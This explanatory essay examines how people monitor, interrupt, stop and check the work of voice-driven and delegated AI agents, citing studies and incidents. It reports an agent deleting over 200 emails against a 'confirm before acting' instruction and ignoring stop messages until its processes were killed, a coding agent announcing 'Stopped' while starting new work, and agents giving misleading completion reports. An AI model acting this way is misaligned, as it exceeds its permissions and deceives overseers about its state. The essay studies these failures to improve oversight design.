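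The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think may explain why the developers didn't watch them work. People with longer tasks might monitor more, or they might leave the room. The four categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work.

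The two studies suggest that people check on an agent occasionally or react when something seems odd. If so, an alert about an unexpected payment will protect the consultant better than a live log she won't read.

### Redirecting a running agent

Developers who caught a mistake often found it hard to correct while the agent was running. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent given the right context "doesn't get back on track", so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Starting again is reasonable with code nobody has used yet, but less useful after the agent has canceled a hotel room.

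Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a code project. After 60% of the actions the agent had needed in an uninterrupted run, they sent it a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, and the other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message.

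Without the extra message, Opus completed only 13%, so it clearly used the new information. But those uninterrupted runs never received the missing requirement, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse it is to tell an agent something late than at the start. The messages also never made the agent's earlier work invalid, which makes this test easier than changing the day of a trip after booking a flight. Today's models are considerably stronger than Opus 4.5, but Zou and colleagues also found a problem that may be harder for users to spot. In tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the added requirement, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average when it received the extra message, so someone watching the log would have seen plenty of activity but no useful result.

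*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison for speech. The researchers interrupted voice models mid-reply with information that should have changed the rest of the reply. No model passed more than half of the cases. Failures fell by 40.2% in matching conversations without the mid-reply interruption, so the interruption itself caused many of the errors.

Corrections within a single sentence are also difficult. Lin and colleagues tested systems on recordings in which the speaker changed a detail partway through. GPT-Realtime did best, succeeding 58.8% of the time, while a cascaded system succeeded 17.6% of the time. In one recording, a traveler asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 started its search more than two seconds before the traveler had finished, and searched for Rome. The cascaded system also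 used Rome, because its speech recognizer had finalized the first part of the sentence before the correction arrived.

In *Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a saved record, a plan or a request that software can carry out. If the user makes a correction before that point, the system only has to change its interpretation, but after it the system may have to cancel or repair something. The boundary need not fall at the end of a sentence, since an agent that isn't sure what the user meant can keep waiting after she stops talking.

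When several tasks are running, the system also has to work out which one a correction applies to. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who has asked for a browser game and a snack plan and then says "make it sixty dollars". The Jarvis software sits between a voice model and its backend. It keeps a numbered version of every task and has a model choose from a list of possible changes, such as "change version 1 of the snack plan". If the model gives its choice a probability below 80%, the software changes no task, and another model answers or asks the user what she meant. If the task has changed in the meantime, the software ignores the choice.

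Jarvis completed 192 of the 278 τ-Voice tasks, while Qwen Audio Agent completed 29. Both used the same voice model and backend, so the difference came from how the software coordinated them. Jarvis's developers ran this comparison. Qwen Audio Agent's score was also very low, so other systems would probably gain less from Jarvis's approach.

### "Friday", "Thursday, not Friday", "stop"

The consultant says, "Move the dinner to Friday." Half a minute later she remembers that she will be in Chicago on Thursday evening and says, "Thursday, not Friday." Then a client calls, and she says, "Stop."

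The correction should update the existing task. If the application treats it as a new request, she may end up with two dinner reservations. After the update, the application can discard a list of free tables for Friday that arrives late, just as it would an outdated flight search.

If a late confirmation shows that the restaurant has already booked Friday, the voice model shouldn't announce it as a success. The application still has to keep the record, because the booking now has to be undone.

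When a user says "stop", the voice model goes quiet, which gives the impression that all work has stopped. But according to OpenAI's guide, "Interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work running."

1. It blocks all further changes immediately, before it works out whether she meant the voice, the dinner or the whole trip. A short pause costs little if she only wanted quiet.
2. It sends a cancellation to the backend and waits for confirmation.
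3. It checks the restaurant's own record. The restaurant may have made the change even if its reply got lost on the way back.
4. It tells her what it has found, and asks before undoing anything.

| What the restaurant's record shows | An accurate report |
|---|---|
| The dinner is still on Wednesday | "I've stopped. Your dinner is still on Wednesday." |
| The dinner is now on Thursday | "The restaurant had already moved it to Thursday. Which day do you want?" |
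| There are bookings for Wednesday and Friday | "There's an extra booking for Friday. Should I cancel it?" |
| The restaurant hasn't answered | "I've stopped, but I don't know yet whether the restaurant made the change." |

The third step also matters if she later says "carry on". An application that receives no reply might send the booking again and create a duplicate. OpenAI recommends giving each action its own identifier so that the application can recognize completed work after a lost connection.

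"Stop" can refer to several processes, and ordinary controls affect different ones.

| What the user does | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Talks over the assistant | The current speech | The task |
| Mutes the updates | The notifications | The task |
| Hangs up | The voice connection | The task |
| Closes the browser tab | The display | Work on the server |
| Cancels the task | Steps the agent hasn't taken | The effects of steps it has taken |

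Some systems make these distinctions deliberately. In the phone assistant described in *Richard* (2026), hanging up ends the voice connection but leaves the work running, and cancellation is a separate command. According to Cloudflare's *Agents SDK v0.12.4* (2026), the company's chat software for agents now continues a reply on the server when the user closes the tab or loses the connection, unless the developer chooses otherwise. This helps when a user loses signal in a train tunnel, but it is dangerous when someone closes the tab to stop an agent that is doing something wrong.

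### What "got it" leaves open

If a user says "Thursday, not Friday" and the voice model replies "Got it", the reply doesn't confirm that the agent has the correct day. The model may have misheard the user, or the change may not have reached the agent.

Ultravox, another system that Lin and colleagues tested, usually spoke before acting, beginning 88% of its responses with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". On average, it started speaking 3.9 seconds after the user finished and first used a tool at 6.0 seconds. If a tool call then failed, the user would already have heard that the check was under way.

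A message from the backend can be equally misleading. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) explains that when the backend accepts a task, this means only that the request has arrived. The task may still be queued. In *Richard*, the assistant saves a correction while the current attempt continues with the old request. When that attempt ends, the user has to confirm before the new version runs. If the consultant's assistant worked this way, it could truthfully say "got it" while the agent was still booking Friday.

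A more useful reply would state the change and its status: "Thursday instead of Friday. I haven't booked anything yet." The application should supply the second sentence from its records.

Similarly, when a task ends, the user may not hear all of the agent's report, even if the agent sent it in full, because she interrupted it, lost the connection or took out her earphones. The voice agents that He and colleagues tested often left out part of a report after an interruption, even though the backend had completed its work.

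Applications can deal with this by recording the work and the delivery of its result separately. Wang and colleagues count an answer as delivered only when the user's device reports that it played in full. The system described in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can repeat a failed delivery without repeating the task, so the consultant can hear about the hotel again without the agent booking a second room. Even full playback doesn't prove that she was listening, so anything she has to act on, such as a hotel with no rooms, should also appear as a notification that stays until she opens it.

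### When the stop command fails

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the safety researcher whose agent deleted her email despite being told to "confirm before acting". In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her main inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one.

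Yue saw what was happening and sent messages ordering the agent to stop, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported from her screenshots. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes another screenshot, in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

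These reports all rely on Yue's own posts, so having several of them doesn't make the story more certain. But she was there, and the screenshots include both her messages and the agent's replies. Her account is good evidence that an agent can continue after its user has noticed the problem and told it to stop, though it doesn't show how often this happens. The agent also admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again. That promise gives no more assurance than "got it", because an apology in a chat doesn't change the agent's permissions.

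Yue's case shows the weakness of stopping an agent by sending it a message. The agent may not read the message until it has finished a batch of actions, or it may read it and carry on. A spoken "stop" has the same weakness if the application just passes it to the agent as text. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the agent responded.

A stop button can fail if the software behind it has a fault. A user reported in a Cursor forum post, *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, that an agent kept running commands. A reply in the thread called it a critical bug, noting that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction" and immediately started a new task. The suggested remedies were to close the terminal or restart Cursor. This is only one case, but it shows why an application should check that work has stopped before announcing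 it.

A stop command that works can still come too late. Suppose the consultant hears a progress report every 30 seconds. If a mistake begins at a random moment, she waits 15 seconds on average for the next report. Listening takes 5 seconds, and saying "stop" and having the system process the command takes another 3.

15 + 5 + 3 = 23 seconds

An agent that deletes an email every two seconds would delete 11 more in that time. More frequent reports would reduce the number, but few people would put up with a voice that interrupts every five seconds. Slowing down actions that are hard to reverse is more practical. Xu and colleagues describe a robot controller called MIRA that plans its movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time, so it can still cancel the rest. Similarly, an email agent could move ten messages to the trash, report this and wait before continuing.

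The user also needs a way to stop the agent from wherever she is. A button on her phone could tell the application to refuse all further tool calls, or withdraw the agent's access to her email account. Either would work without the agent reading a message, provided the control doesn't run through the program that has gone wrong. A button also avoids the risk of the speech recognizer missing "stop" in a noisy taxi. Neither control can recall an email the agent has already sent, and cutting off access halfway through a hotel change could leave the consultant with two rooms or none.

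## Checking the finished work

An hour after the consultant put her phone away, the agent reports that her trip is now on Thursday. The airline, the hotel and the restaurant have all confirmed, and the direct flight cost $310 more. All of this is true, but the agent never moved her Thursday evening flight home, so she is booked to leave the night before Friday's meeting.

In a chat, she would probably have changed the ticket herself on the airline's website and seen both flights together. After delegating, she has more to check: a flight, a hotel room, a dinner, a draft note and the dozens of steps behind them. She also didn't see the agent make its choices. She relies mainly on the agent's own summary, and if the agent overlooked the flight home while it worked, it may well overlook it again in the summary.

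### An old problem with automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Companies automated a process because a computer could control it better than a person, then asked a person to check that the computer was controlling it properly. Operators also lost the knowledge they used to gain by doing the work. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time for that. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

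The consultant is better off in one respect, because her itinerary doesn't change while she studies it. She can take ten minutes, and she only has to judge the trip, not the agent's method of searching for flights. But because she didn't arrange the trip herself, she lacks the mental picture of it that might have reminded her of the flight home.

### Code that looks fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work in *Looks Fine to Me*. One of the researchers, Pattie Maes, had argued for software agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman. The team began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the system had done well before. Some skipped checks on purpose. Others realized only later that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an article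 the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

The team then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. In every task, an agent wrote a function and put it directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, a mistake the checks didn't catch. The team warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the file before handing it over.

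Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although they went beyond the compulsory checks in 65. The 43 cases where they didn't fix it went wrong at different points.

| Where the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
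| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code had to add up customers' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Similarly, if the consultant asks the general question "Did everything go through?", the agent can truthfully say yes. Asking "When do I fly home?" would expose the mistake, but she has to think to ask it.

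People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second, but their average confidence hardly changed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

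More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for travel, a person who has booked many trips by hand will check the agent's work better than someone who has delegated just as many.

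The researchers also looked for signs a system could use to detect that its user wasn't checking properly. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing data, but none of these signals reliably separated the defects people caught from the ones they missed. Time was a clearer sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so spending five more minutes won't necessarily reveal a mistake. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), so software that measures attention by counting keystrokes could wrongly classify careful readers as idle.

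Seeing the agent visibly fail did not make people more careful overall. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. They fixed half of the defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so this is just a hint that alertness fades quickly.

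The 39% figure depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted, as the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant also admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. On the other hand, two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, which gave people much more reason to look closely than they would have with an agent that is right 19 times out of 20.

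### Which display helps people find errors?

A good display might help a reviewer ask the right question. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

Participants in the first study used the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Many found it wordy and repetitive, and they missed errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three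 items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants had to decide whether each of the agent's answers was correct.

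| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' comments suggest another explanation. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart mainly showed the process. "Find the booking, search Thursday's flights, change the flight, get confirmation" would look reasonable to the consultant too. Evidence could also wrongly reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

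For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% correctly with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors.

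When people found an error, they found it faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. With so few participants, both figures are imprecise, and the true effect on speed could be zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks added to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent reported meeting it. The consultant might see one beside "Trip moved to Thursday". An entry in the list of assumptions, such as "I assumed that only the outbound flight needs to change", would help her more. Participants particularly liked this list, but the agent can include only the assumptions it identifies, and some participants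 worried that a short list meant something was missing.

### Reading a report or hearing it

None of these displays is available in a phone call. If the consultant listens to the agent's report in a taxi, she hears it one word at a time.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words a minute. A 240-word report therefore takes about a minute to read and about a minute and a half to hear.

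Faster playback can close this gap. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read and listen to matched texts. Participants understood speech well at 270 words a minute, about as fast as they read, but their comprehension dropped steeply at 315. A report full of dates and prices may need a slower pace. Brysbaert cites research that put the ideal speed for dense radio news at 170 words a minute.

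Control matters more than speed. As Brysbaert points out, listeners have little control over the pace and can't go back to something they misunderstood. The consultant can ask a voice model to repeat itself, but it may phrase the answer differently or leave something out. A reader can also skip to what matters. Brysbaert cites an estimate that people scan a text for particular words at 650 words a minute. At that rate, she could scan the whole report in 22 seconds.

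Comparing two versions is even harder by ear. If the old and new itineraries were side by side on a screen, she could see that the date of the flight home hadn't changed. When she listens, she has to remember the old itinerary while the voice model reads out the new one.

### Speaking the request, reading the result

An obvious compromise is to speak the request and read the result, since people can speak quickly and check text quickly. Riegel and colleagues summarize a 2024 experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues in which each participant communicated with a virtual agent using all four combinations of spoken or typed input and spoken or written output. The results suggested that speaking and reading could be very efficient, but people liked it less than typing and reading, which gave them more control and freedom. These findings on efficiency and preference don't show which combination helps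 people catch mistakes.

Riegel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people searched for information by speaking or typing. Those who spoke reported less mental effort and more enjoyment, though the results depended on how clearly defined their goal was. In a study of educational robots, voice engaged students more than text, but they preferred text for reviewing the material. A written report is therefore the better default for delegated work, even for someone who enjoys talking to the agent. The consultant can make her request in the taxi, hear one sentence when the work is done, and read the full report when she arrives.

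A driver has to wait longer to read it. Until then, the spoken report could cover what changed and what didn't: "You fly out on Thursday at 9:40. I haven't changed your flight home, which is also on Thursday." That takes about ten seconds and makes the problem obvious. The driver can check the hotel terms and the draft note later, if the agent chose bookings she can still cancel by then.

Written text also suits many blind people. A screen reader lets them jump between headings, repeat a line or hear a name spelled out, which gives them more control than a voice model's summary does. Many can also listen quickly. Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, tested 1,409 volunteers with questions spoken at different speeds and found that visually impaired people generally had higher listening rates than sighted people.

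Listeners can miss the tone of fast speech, however. *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions* (Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia, 2024) reports surveys in which visually impaired people could recognize confidence and doubt in short sentences at up to 1.5 times normal speed, and sighted people at up to twice normal speed. A voice agent therefore shouldn't rely on sounding hesitant, but should express doubt in words, such as "I couldn't confirm the dinner", which are clear at any speed the listener can follow.

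Blind users also have plenty to check. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent on their computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, and four other models did worse when the researchers reran the same commands. Some failures occurred because the agent lost track of a condition in the request or ended the task at the wrong point.

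The displays in the Microsoft study relied on screenshots and highlighting, which are of little help to these users. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that an agent often changes a web page before the user can inspect the result. An accessible report can solve both problems by stating the old and new values in text, for example "Hotel: was Wednesday night, now Thursday night."

### Does a humanlike voice earn too much trust?

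A voice model can sound as fluent reporting an unfinished job as it does reporting a finished one. People may also enjoy talking to it, as those in the search experiment did, but that does not mean they believe its mistakes.

Riegel and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which ninth-grade students used a voice assistant for programming. The students considered it competent, although about 30% of its feedback was wrong. They trusted it too much, but the voice may not have been the cause, since beginners could easily miss the same mistakes in written feedback.

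Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same correct and incorrect reports in writing, in a flat voice and in a humanlike voice, then counting how many incorrect reports they accept. Participants in the Microsoft study grew more confident in wrong answers even though they heard no voice, so making an assistant sound more robotic probably wouldn't solve the problem.

### Losing the skill to check

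Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use. They also need practice, with feedback, to develop the knowledge to handle unusual problems. Automated plants at the time could rely on operators who had once run plants by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said something similar about programming: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". This is a personal impression, and the team's experiment couldn't confirm it because each person took part in only one session. But such a loss would matter, because better programmers caught more defects in the experiment.

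Frequent users did not catch fewer defects, which is weak evidence that relying on agents doesn't quickly ruin people's judgment. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and frequent users may have been better at checking to begin with.

Some skills are safe to lose, such as remembering which menu on the airline's website changes a seat. But the consultant does need to know that moving a trip involves the flight home, or she won't check it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator. The consultant could occasionally arrange a trip herself, though few people would do this just for practice. Bainbridge's final irony also applies here. The automated systems that need human intervention least often may require the most training, because their operators get so little experience on the job.

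### Making mistakes easier to find

Evidence is most useful when it comes from outside the agent. If an agent changes one of two flights, the airline's itinerary shows both, while a screenshot the agent chose may show only the one it changed. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents choose evidence to suit the task and the user. For a data-processing program, the evidence could be a short note on how the program handled missing values, which many users would understand more easily than the code. The proposal leaves open how much material people can review before their judgment suffers.

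An application could compare the trip's records from before and after the task and list every item, including those the agent did not change. The list would then include "Flight home: Thursday evening, unchanged" whether or not the agent had considered it.

Tests can find mistakes without relying on anyone's attention. The application could check that the flight home leaves after Friday's meeting, but someone has to specify that requirement, preferably before the work starts. An agent that writes its own tests may repeat its original misunderstanding in them. Passing tests can also lead people to stop looking for mistakes. A participant in the programming study said of the test cases and compulsory checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems explain what the passed checks establish and highlight the requirements that remain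 untested.

A second model can review the first one's work. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that AI often gave blind users unreliable answers, including invented details, and that users had to verify the answers themselves. It suggests an untested design in which one model writes an answer while others check the facts and remove instructions that depend on sight. For the trip, the reviewer should receive the consultant's original words and the airline's record. If it gets only the first agent's summary, it cannot discover the missing change. Even with the records, two similar models may overlook the same thing.

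Sampling saves effort by checking only some tasks thoroughly. Suppose one task in ten contains a hidden mistake and the consultant examines ten finished tasks. If she catches every mistake she looks at, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If she catches only 39% of them, as the programmers did, the chance falls to 33%. Ten clean reviews would then be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Sampling also can't catch mistakes in tasks she doesn't examine, so it suits a company that handles thousands of similar bookings better than one person with an important meeting.

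Being able to undo an agent's action gives people more time to find mistakes and fix them at little cost. If the airline allows free changes until midnight, the consultant can read the agent's report over dinner and still move her flight home. The report should state this deadline, because after midnight she may have to buy a new ticket to fix a mistake.

### When checking the result is enough

Many results are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can see that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how a program sorted it. The consultant can confirm that her flight is direct and leaves on Thursday without retracing the agent's search. Reading the log would waste her time, and she might miss a wrong result because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

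A user can rely on checking the finished work when she can say what a correct result requires and verify it herself. She can do this for an alphabetized list because alphabetical order has a complete definition. A good trip has no complete definition, and a user who asks an agent to book one may not mention the flight home because it seems too obvious.

The result may also not show everything the agent did. Bhosale and colleagues marked many voice-agent runs as failures even though they ended in the correct state, because of how the agent got there or what it said. If the consultant's agent had moved both flights correctly but emailed the client along the way, her itinerary would look right, and she would have to check her sent mail to find out about the email.
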